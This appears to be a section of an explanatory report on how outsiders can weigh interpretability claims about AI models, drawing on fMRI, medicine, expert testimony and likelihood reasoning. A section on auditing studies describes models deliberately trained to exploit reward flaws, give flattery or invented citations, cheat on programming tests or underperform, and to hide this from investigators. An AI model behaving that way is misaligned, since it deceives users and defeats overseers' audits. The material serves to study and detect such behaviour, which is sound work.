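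External evidence still has an advantage over inspection. Most people can understand that a model diagnosed 940 of 1,000 new patients correctly, and an independent hospital can repeat the test without the developer's code. But a patient relying on this result has to trust whoever did the counting and ask whether the 1,000 patients were similar to them.

### A track record for an interpretability method

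Interpretability methods may not be able to earn trust in the same way. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy or what happened to the patient, but a claim that a certain feature caused a model to lie often can't be checked against anything comparable. Oh (2024) notes in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that researchers even dispute whether a true explanation exists.

Each source of evidence in computational reliabilism is therefore harder to apply:

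| Source | For a diagnostic model | For an interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check the code, and compare diagnoses with biopsies | Check the code, and compare the predicted effects of interventions with the observed ones |
| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built models agree on the same patients | See whether different methods or settings find the same mechanism |
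| History of implementations | Count past diagnoses that proved right or wrong | Count past findings that others replicated or overturned |
| Expert knowledge | Doctors judge whether a diagnosis fits the patient | Researchers judge whether an account makes sense, which shows only that it is plausible |

Some of this evidence already exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without an explanation, and measuring how often proposed interventions succeed. Researchers can also use models whose decision rule they already know, as in *Pando* (2026).

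Even a good record of predicting the effects of interventions would leave some doubt, because an intervention can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu (2026) put this as "Validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

Robustness results are mixed too. Lin and Liu cite a comparison of a large and a small sparse autoencoder trained on the same data, in which about a third of the large one's features were missing from the small one. The large one may simply capture more, but the features found evidently depend partly on the autoencoder's size.

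Without an answer key, it is also hard to say how much passing a test should raise confidence in an account of a mechanism. Suppose true accounts pass a test 95% of the time. If false accounts pass it 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19, and someone who was 50% confident in an account should be 95% confident after it passes. If false accounts pass 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.6, and the same person should be only 61% confident. Researchers can count the false positives of a diagnostic test, but they can't do this for an interpretability method until they know which accounts are false.

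Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions under which a test would single out one mechanism. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for this, although six discussed some assumptions. They also report no such section in a second set of 30 papers, but the people who classified those papers used only the title, abstract and publication details, so they could not have seen one in the main text.

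Oh uses computational reliabilism to argue that explanation methods can give scientists justified, approximate knowledge if scientists test them thoroughly. But Oh is mainly concerned with what an explanation reveals about nature. Suppose a model predicts a disease from tissue samples, and an explanation highlights a protein. Laboratory experiments could confirm that the protein plays a part in the disease, which would be valuable, but they would not show that the model had used the protein. Even a long record of such discoveries would therefore not establish that the method describes models faithfully.

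### Does opacity discredit every claim about a model's insides?

The usual definition of opacity does not imply that every claim about the inside of an opaque model is untrustworthy. Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to someone who does not know all of its relevant elements. That person may still know a good deal about the process. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), climate models are partly opaque to the scientists who build and use them, but those scientists still know many of the equations inside.

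Outsiders can sometimes establish a fact about a secret model without seeing its full formula. Researchers know, for example, that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Claims about the effect of an intervention can also be tested. When Marks and colleagues removed features that seemed irrelevant to a person's profession, their classifier became much more accurate on balanced data. That result would hold even if some of the feature labels were slightly wrong.

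If no claim about the insides of neural networks deserved belief, the evidence for distrust wouldn't deserve it either. People know that some x-ray models relied on shoulder position, and that some saliency maps ignore the model, because researchers made such claims and tested them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes some methods that found meaningful features people could act on, and other cases where researchers could not tell which of several features was the true cause. Both kinds of result came from opaque models, so a reader who knows only that a model is opaque cannot tell which kind they are looking at.

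## How far do comparisons with brain scans, medicines and human judgement hold?

People who cannot check an interpretability result can judge it by comparing it with something more familiar. Critics cite the scan that appeared to show brain activity in a dead fish. Defenders of opaque AI reply that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody can observe a judge's reasoning directly either. Most of these comparisons are about whether to trust an AI's answers, and are little help in deciding whether to trust an explanation of how it works.

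### What the dead salmon showed

Researchers often describe interpretability as a kind of neuroscience, with a network in place of the brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this comparison as a warning. Functional MRI tracks brain activity indirectly by measuring changes in blood oxygen in many small cubes called voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found voxels whose signal changed with the task.

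The salmon result came from the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone would produce an average of 130 "active" voxels (130,000 × 0.001). The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive at 5%, each voxel would have to reach p < 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, no active regions remained when the researchers reanalysed the salmon data with a statistical check for chance findings.

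Uncorrected findings about living people could still be true. But an uncorrected scan will show some active voxels whether or not the brain responds to the task, so finding them barely changes the odds that it does. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* points out that correction can also hide real effects, and that researchers disagree about whether this is worse than reporting false ones.

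### How neuroscience responded

In 2009, between 25% and 40% of fMRI articles reported no correction for multiple tests. By 2012, the share had fallen to about 10%. The study that showed the need for correction by finding apparent brain activity in a dead salmon may not have caused the drop.

A 2016 study by Eklund and colleagues found that some widely used corrections still let through too many false positives. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Eklund and colleagues later estimated that about 10% of fMRI papers had used the most problematic version, and they considered papers with no correction even more doubtful.

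*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other problems that came to light around the same time. Many studies had too few participants. Some reported inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour because their analyses were not independent. For example, researchers might choose a brain region for its strong correlation and then measure that correlation in the same data. Different groups also got different results when they analysed the same dataset to answer the same question.

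Another problem with interpreting brain scans, reverse inference, has a close parallel in interpretability. A researcher sees activity in a region that earlier studies linked to fear and concludes that the person was afraid, but the region may have many other functions. Someone makes the same kind of inference if they conclude that a model was deceiving its users because a "deception" feature was active, since that feature may also respond to fiction about deception.

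Neuroscientists still disagree about how to present their results. Brain images usually show only the regions that pass a statistical threshold. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also show weaker results, in fainter colours. In one of their examples, the usual image showed a single active region, on the right side of the brain. The fuller image of the same data showed responses across the brain, and the two sides looked much more alike. Showing weaker results also revealed that groups analysing the same dataset had agreed more than people had recognised.

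Someone looking at the first image could easily conclude that the task uses only one side of the brain. A report that a model's "deception" feature was active can mislead in a similar way if it leaves out the other features that were active.

### Networks are easier to test than brains

The comparison with brain scans fails in two ways. Interpretability researchers have better controls than neuroscientists, but they also face a problem that correcting for multiple comparisons, as the dead salmon study did, cannot solve.

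Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, while fMRI gives a noisy and indirect measure of brain activity. They can also copy a network, run it again on the same input, or switch off any part of it. The random-network test, which scrambles everything a copy of the network has learned, takes a few lines of code and has no equivalent for a patient's brain. Researchers can also randomise only some of the layers, or use a copy saved partway through training. The saved copy can help show whether a pattern was there before the model became good at a task.

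Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the apparent emotional response in a dead salmon's brain scan. The same correction cannot show which of several incompatible explanations is right when they fit a neural network equally well, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the original salmon as the easier problem.

The dead salmon study gives people good reason to ask whether researchers have tried their method on something where it should find nothing, but it does not justify dismissing a result that has passed this test. In neuroscience, too, the lesson was to improve the analysis, and researchers kept scanning brains.

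### Do brain images persuade people?

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether non-experts find a claim more convincing when it comes with neuroscience. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. The bad explanations mostly restated the finding. Some explanations of both kinds also contained a sentence about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic.

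People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they included an irrelevant sentence about the brain, but experts did not. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The added sentence attributed this to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain the mistake.

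The sentence also made the explanations longer, and longer explanations may seem better. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying.

Brain images seemed to have a similar effect at first. In *Seeing is believing* (2008), McCabe and Castel gave students short articles with faulty reasoning. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and maths involve the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

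Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to replicate this result in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, they found that a brain image had little or no persuasive effect. The evidence that irrelevant neuroscience persuades people is therefore much stronger for words than for pictures.

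It is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent experiment with maps or lists of a model's features. In the closest experiment described in this report, by Karny and colleagues, a chart of a chatbot's personality traits may have raised trust slightly. But the chart was meant to be informative, so the experiment could not show whether irrelevant findings about a model's internals impress people.

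If the neuroscience results carry over, the label on a feature should influence non-experts more than the picture around it. Like Weisberg and colleagues' sentences about the frontal lobe, "The model emptied the files while its guilt feature was active" sounds like an explanation even if the feature had no effect on the model's behaviour. But people may find neuroscience persuasive because they already believe that the brain explains behaviour, and they may not think of features in the same way. A feature can also be relevant to the model's behaviour, whereas Weisberg and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant sentences.

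### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London (2019) defends opaque medical AI by comparing it with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that demonstrated accuracy can also matter more than an explanation in medical AI.

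The comparison with medicines relies on controlled trials. Researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or a placebo, so the two groups should differ only in treatment and by chance. If the treated patients do better by more than chance would explain, the treatment works, whatever its mechanism.

Trials can also show that a treatment is harmful even when the account of how it works is convincing. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress these beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients who took one of the two drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

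This supports London's view that test results should count for more than a plausible story. The argument applies to an AI only if someone has tested the AI in a comparable way, and accuracy on stored scans is weaker evidence than a trial. A trial shows what happens to patients when doctors use a treatment. A model can be accurate on past records and still do harm in use, like the network that rated patients with asthma as low risk. A developer can also update a model after the test, whereas an aspirin tablet is chemically the same as the tablets in the trial.

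The comparison breaks down completely when people use it to defend an account of how a model works. Suppose a doctor in 1950 believed that aspirin relieves pain by relaxing the muscles. A trial in which aspirin relieved pain would have confirmed that the drug worked, but the doctor would still have been wrong about the mechanism. The same distinction applies to AI:

| Claim | Good evidence for a medicine | Good evidence for an AI system |
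|---|---|---|
| It helps patients | A trial in which some patients take the medicine and others take a placebo | A trial in which some doctors use the system and others do not |
| It works through a particular mechanism | Experiments that block the mechanism and check whether the effect disappears | Interventions on the model, with controls |
| An account of the mechanism helps people use it | A trial in which only some patients receive the account | A trial in which only some doctors see the explanation |

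Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If patients did better when their doctors saw saliency maps, hospitals would have a good reason to use the maps, even if the maps helped only by drawing attention to suspicious areas that the model ignored.

Knowing the mechanism can still be useful. Once researchers found that aspirin blocks the production of certain signalling substances, they could explain why it also irritates the stomach and prevents blood clots. London does not deny this, but defends opaque systems rather than explanations of them. Medicine's history of confident but mistaken theories is a reason to be cautious about interpretability results as well.

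### Are people just as opaque?

A third comparison is with human judgement. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, ask whether people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this line of thought the equal opacity argument. It goes roughly as follows:

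1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and make up reasons afterwards without realising it.
2. Others nevertheless accept such reasons as good enough.
3. It would be unfair to hold AI to a higher standard, so an AI that gives similar reasons should be good enough too.

Experiments on choice blindness support the first step. In one, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

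Peters objects that even if people are often mistaken about their reasons, it does not follow that human decisions are never more transparent than an algorithm's. His main objection is that giving a reason can change what a person does next. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with equally little, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to stick to her stated reason. Peters calls such reasons regulative, and argues that the programs that explain an AI's decisions have nothing similar.

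He finds some support in later experiments on choice blindness. When participants chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had first rejected and then defended. In another experiment, many people accepted false feedback about their own political views. The resulting change in their views could last at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for the view attributed to them.

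This makes the reasons people give a better guide to their future decisions, but they can still be false about past ones. The participants who kept choosing the second face had given a false account of their first choice. Similarly, a recruiter may give a rejected applicant a false reason for her rejection, even if the recruiter follows that reason from then on.

Peters' contrast may also be weaker for language models. He has in mind systems in which a separate program explains a decision after it has been made. When a chatbot writes down a reason, that text may affect its later answers in the same conversation. But the chatbot doesn't risk its reputation if it ignores the reason, and it may give a different one in a new conversation.

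*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard on different grounds, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One possible reason is that people share a similar body, brain and upbringing, which makes their mistakes easier to anticipate. A tired radiologist may overlook a small tumour, but will not base a diagnosis on text printed in the corner of the scan. However, Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments suggest that people overestimate how much this similarity tells them about others.

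Accountability is another reason to demand more of AI than of people. Peters describes a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions make up for some of the weaknesses of individual judgement. For example, a judge has to follow legal norms, and a higher court can correct the decision. Society can require similar checks when a court or hospital uses AI, and can hold the organisation responsible. Maclure's argument therefore justifies higher demands on AI mainly where such checks are missing.

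The debate is largely about how much transparency people can fairly demand. Even if the equal opacity argument succeeded, it would not make an AI's explanation more likely to be true. If anything, the choice blindness experiments are a reason to doubt fluent explanations from both people and AI.

Zerilli has also proposed a standard that outsiders could test. An AI's explanations should let people predict its outputs at least as well as human decision-makers' reasons let others predict their decisions. Meeting this standard would help someone who has to work with the AI, but the explanations could still be unfaithful, like the ones that concealed a bail model's use of race in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment.

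### Pictures of black holes

In 2019, newspapers printed the first image of a black hole's shadow, and hardly any of their readers could check how astronomers had produced it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* uses this field to argue that people can establish how reliable an opaque method is without examining its inner workings. If they can do this when studying such distant and extreme objects, they should be able to do it in many ordinary settings too.

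Astronomers computed the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from signals recorded by radio telescopes across the world. Each pair of telescopes supplied a small part of the information needed for a picture. Many very different pictures fit such sparse data equally well, so an algorithm has to add assumptions, for example about how smooth the picture should be. With the wrong assumptions, astronomers might just find the ring they expected.

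*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes two precautions against this. Four teams first produced images without seeing one another's work, using two different types of algorithm, and all four found a ring. The astronomers then created synthetic data from pictures they had drawn, including a disc with no hole to test whether the algorithms would produce a ring where there was none. They ran the algorithms on these data and chose settings by comparing the results with the original pictures.

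The public accepted the black hole image without being able to check it, but specialists could check it, so the image is a weaker example of trust in a black box than it seems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* considers the simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, opaque, but not the current imaging procedures. Scientists do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail.

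Astronomers may adopt more opaque methods because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. The 2019 black hole image, for example, used observations from 2017. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but a model that depends on the simulations could inherit their faults. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that machine learning should be trusted only where other methods provide independent checks, and that there is little need for interpretable models in those cases.

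Interpretability researchers can take both precautions. They can test their methods on networks with a known decision rule, which serve the same purpose as synthetic data, and separate teams can study the same model with different methods. But two saliency methods that both trace edges will agree on the outline of a bird, whether or not the model uses it. Astronomers also had a theory that predicted a ring and its approximate size, while no comparable theory predicts what researchers should find inside a language model.

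### Do analogies help people use AI advice?

Comparisons like these are meant to help people understand something unfamiliar. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested whether analogies help non-experts use an AI's advice, but they did not test analogies for findings about a model's internals.

He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, asked 280 people to detect skin cancer with the help of an imperfect AI. Its explanations used medical concepts that most participants did not know. Some participants also received analogies. The paper illustrates the idea with an example about prostate cancer, in which a certain pattern of glands is "definitely a sign" of the disease, just as a horn on the head identifies a unicorn.

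The analogies did not help people decide when to follow the AI. A plain statement of how the medical concept related to the diagnosis, without the analogy, worked better. People who saw it rejected the AI's correct advice less often, but they also accepted its wrong advice more often.

An analogy can mislead by making evidence seem stronger than it is, as the unicorn comparison shows. A horn is enough to identify a unicorn because only unicorns have one, but few medical signs are that conclusive. Someone who doesn't know the medicine cannot tell whether the comparison exaggerates.

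An earlier experiment used analogies to explain an AI's accuracy. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to decide whether to approve loans, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Some were also told that the AI was 75% accurate, and others were told in addition that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 or the punctuality of French trains.

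| What people saw | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | 54% |
| The advice and the AI's accuracy | 55% |
| The advice, the accuracy and an analogy | 48% |

The AI was right in seven of the ten cases, so people would have done better by always following it. The group with analogies did significantly worse than the others. He and colleagues suspect that people who saw the analogies became more aware that the AI could be wrong but overestimated their own ability. This explanation is uncertain because the group did not follow the AI's advice significantly less often than the others did.

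People found familiar analogies more useful. On a five-point scale, they gave the weather forecast an average of 3.74, the vaccine 3.34 and the French trains 2.42. People who knew the subject of their analogy well also felt they understood the AI better, but they did not use its advice any better.

People might also transfer their feelings about an analogy's subject to the AI. In an experiment in He's (2025) dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, one participant who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong wrote that they "thought the same of the system". Of the 57 people who were dissatisfied with their analogy, eight said they did not trust its subject.

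He and colleagues tested this with another 248 people, each of whom saw all three analogies. On a six-point scale, participants trusted the vaccine most (4.36), followed by the forecast (3.85) and the trains (3.57). These differences had no significant effect on how often they followed the AI's advice or how many loans they judged correctly. Distrust of an analogy's subject may therefore affect how people talk about an AI more than how they use it, at least when they can also rely on their own judgement.

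## What can someone without access to the model reasonably go on?

A juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other has to decide whom to believe without being able to settle the question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice in this position can make a reasonable choice. Goldman is the philosopher whose theory of knowledge Durán and Formanek adapted for computer simulations. He considers five kinds of evidence:

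- the arguments that the experts give for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- credentials and other experts' assessments of their competence
- interests and biases
- track records

People who read about interpretability often don't have two experts to compare. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that most methods require a model's weights and activations, which the developers of powerful models often keep private. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, examined it with its own tools and published the findings. Outside critics can question the method, but they can't rerun the analysis without access to the model.

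### How the five kinds of evidence fare

An expert's argument usually depends on statements that a novice can't check, but Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because people can practise them. In interpretability, a critic might object that a random network would produce the same finding. A reader can see whether the researchers respond with a test, even without understanding the details. But a company's own report contains such exchanges only if the company chooses to include them.

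Credentials show that established experts consider someone competent, so they are only as reliable as those experts' judgement. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession's real expertise was doubtful despite its many credentials. Interpretability still lacks agreed standards, according to Orgad and colleagues, so a good degree shows that a researcher knows the current methods but is weaker evidence that those methods work.

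Peer review has similar limits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. A later paper found that both were partly right, but that their experiments differed too much to compare directly. Until then, a reader of either paper would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

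Interests are often easier to find out about than competence. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference is a reason to be more cautious about a favourable result from a company. It does not prove bias, because companies may choose to fund studies of more promising drugs.

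A company may benefit from reporting a "deception" feature in its own model. The finding makes the product look worse, which is a reason not to invent it, but it also makes the company look able to detect deception, which may reassure customers and regulators. An unflattering finding can therefore still be biased. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and outsiders would find this hard to detect because the experts they consult would share the bias.

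Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an expert can judge this, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. People can also trust a mechanic who fixes their car, even if they don't understand the repair.

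Someone who can't inspect a model's internal mechanism can still check some consequences of a claim about it. If researchers predict that removing a feature will stop a model from inventing citations, anyone can read the model's answers afterwards to check. The record of such interventions is mixed so far. Orgad and colleagues describe successful edits to models, but also a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

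### When agreement counts

If a second team confirms a finding, how much more confident should a reader be? Goldman shows that this depends on how likely the second team would have been to agree if the finding were false. Let X be a confirmation by one team and Y a confirmation by another. The likelihood ratio of both together is

[P(X if true) / P(X if false)] × [P(Y if true and X) / P(Y if false and X)].

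If the other team copies the result, it will agree whether or not the finding is true. The second bracket is then 1, and the team's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a team that agrees only 40% of the time, if it is equally likely to agree whether the finding is true or false.

Suppose each team confirms 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. In one case the teams work independently. In the other, they share data and a method, so once one team has confirmed a finding, the other confirms it 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The figures are invented:

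| Confirmations | If the finding is true | If the finding is false | Likelihood ratio | Someone at 50% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Two independent teams | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| Two teams with the same data and method | 76% | 18% | 4.2 | 81% |

A reader who counted the two correlated teams as independent would be 94% confident when 81% was justified.

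In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is correct for a team that would agree with a result whether or not it was right. But a researcher who follows another team only after checking its past work is more likely to follow it when it is right, so the researcher's agreement is some evidence for the result.

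A second team's confirmation of an interpretability result is much better evidence if the team used a different method and new texts, and would have published a failure to confirm it. Teams at different universities are not fully independent if they use the same tools. Two teams that use the same sparse autoencoder will share its errors, and two that use the same language model to label features may share that model's errors.

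### Questions that separate true results from false ones

A reader could also try to judge the finding itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising for conflicts between experts, because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. But a reader can often find out which tests the researchers ran, even if they can't run or fully understand those tests.

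A test is useful only if true and false results tend to respond to it differently. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look the same and weigh the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. These five questions ask about tests that can separate true results from false ones in a similar way:

| Question | Why a false result may fail | Answer that should raise confidence |
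|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers run the method on a random network? | The method may report the same finding in a network that has learned nothing. | The finding was much weaker or absent in the random network. |
| Did changing the feature change the model's behaviour? | The feature may only accompany the behaviour. | The behaviour changed as predicted, and similar changes to other features had no such effect. |
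| Did the finding predict something new? | The researchers may have fitted their account to examples they had already seen. | They made a prediction first and then tested it on new examples. |
| Did another team repeat it? | The result may depend on one dataset or one choice of settings. | A separate team found it with different data or a different method. |
| Does the wording exceed the test? | A true but modest finding may become a false, stronger claim. | The claim describes only what the researchers measured. |

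Most of these questions closely match checks that Lan and colleagues list for auditors. A good answer to one question doesn't answer the others. For example, a feature that responds to the word "lie" may pass a test on new texts but have no effect on whether the model lies.

To help with the last question, Joshi and colleagues compare common claims with the evidence that usually lies behind them:

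| Method | What people often conclude | What the usual evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | These are the concepts the model uses. | These features are one economical way to rebuild the model's activity. |
| Automatic feature label | This feature stands for the concept in its label. | The label predicts which new texts activate the feature. |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour. | Removing the circuit changed the behaviour on the prompts tested. |

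Readers will rarely find answers to all five questions in a news article, but they may find them in the company's report. If the report doesn't mention a test, how much that matters depends on how hard the test would have been to run. Readers can infer little from a missing replication when nobody outside the company has the model. It is more suspicious when the report leaves out an easy check that the company could have run itself, although researchers sometimes run checks without reporting them.

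Journalists and officials can ask the company the same questions. A hospital or court considering an AI system can also ask for written answers before buying it.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can give an interpretability tool something like a track record by hiding a known behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective.

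*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. The result also doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the study included techniques that work without examining activations. One of these makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things the model would hide in its own replies. In another game of this kind, however, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

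People can't play such a game twice because they already know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

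| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that strengthens an "honesty" direction in the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used another AI to write varied prompts for the model. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

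Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. In one version of the model, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

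The investigator could also find the right clue but not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to misconduct they had no tendency towards, and the investigator followed these false leads. A reader who learns that a model "confessed" after researchers adjusted its activations should ask whether an innocent model would also have confessed.

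Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while behaviours from ordinary training may be more spread out. Their main results also come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Readers also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their success rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the investigator would report one in a normal model. The investigator had ten guesses, so even a successful attempt could include nine wrong ones. For someone who reads that a tool found deception, the rate of false positives matters as much as the success rate. The experiment also did not test whether each feature label was faithful.

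### Who could check on the public's behalf

Lan and colleagues propose a system for auditing interpretability research, with three main parts. Researchers would use a shared platform to post failed replications, corrections and partial results at any time, instead of leaving them scattered across forums and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for auditors. Software would trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and alert everyone following the claim if one of these turned out to be false.

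Guidelines for interpretability studies would help non-experts most if they produced a public record that people could look up. Lan and colleagues point to medicine, where a framework called GRADE rates the certainty of evidence from studies. But their platform has no community of users yet, and they have not settled who would govern or enforce the guidelines. They also warn that a study could pass a checklist and give a false sense of rigour.

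Governments have started to require outside audits of AI companies, but for purposes other than checking interpretability results. A new Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced models to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes these as published plans covering matters such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

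California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that the first sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the second creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the senator who wrote the first bill, describes that bill as a framework for assessing potential safety risks.

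As these sources describe them, the laws concern compliance and safety risks, not whether interpretability results are true. An Illinois auditor might have to consider such a result if a company's safety plan relied on it, for example by promising to use a model's internal features to monitor it for deception. Even then, the auditor could confirm that the company ran the monitor without establishing that the features detect deception. A successful audit therefore does not confirm everything the company has published about its model's internals.

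Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded outside evaluators. These evaluators could be better placed to check an interpretability result, but only if they can run their own tests on the model and publish what they find. A reader who hears that outsiders evaluated a model should ask which claims they tested.

### A reader revises a probability

Suppose a news article reports that a company found a "deception feature" in its chatbot, and that the feature was active while the chatbot gave a customer an innocent explanation. The article adds that the chatbot "knew it was lying". A reader wants to know how much of this to believe.

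She starts with the article's wording, which makes at least three claims: that the label fits the feature, that the chatbot deceived this customer, and that it knew it was lying. She sets the third claim aside because activity in a feature isn't direct evidence of what a chatbot knows. She will accept that the label fits if the feature responds when the chatbot itself deceives someone, not just when it reads or writes about deception. Before looking further, she gives this a 40% chance.

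She then looks up the company's report. All the percentages below are invented, including her starting point:

| What she learns | How often she would learn this if the label fits | If it does not fit | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report does not mention a random-network test. | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 37% |
| Strengthening the feature made the chatbot deceive more, but strengthening other features did not. | 60% | 20% | 3 | 64% |
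| As the researchers had predicted, the feature was active in new lies and inactive in new fiction about lying. | 75% | 25% | 3 | 84% |
| Nobody else has repeated the work, because the company does not release the model. | 95% | 95% | 1 | 84% |

Someone who started at 10% would reach only 47% with the same evidence. The result also depends on how independent the tests were. If the researchers used similar conversations for the intervention and the prediction, one misleading pattern could have produced both successes. The reader might then give the prediction a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and would end at 73%.

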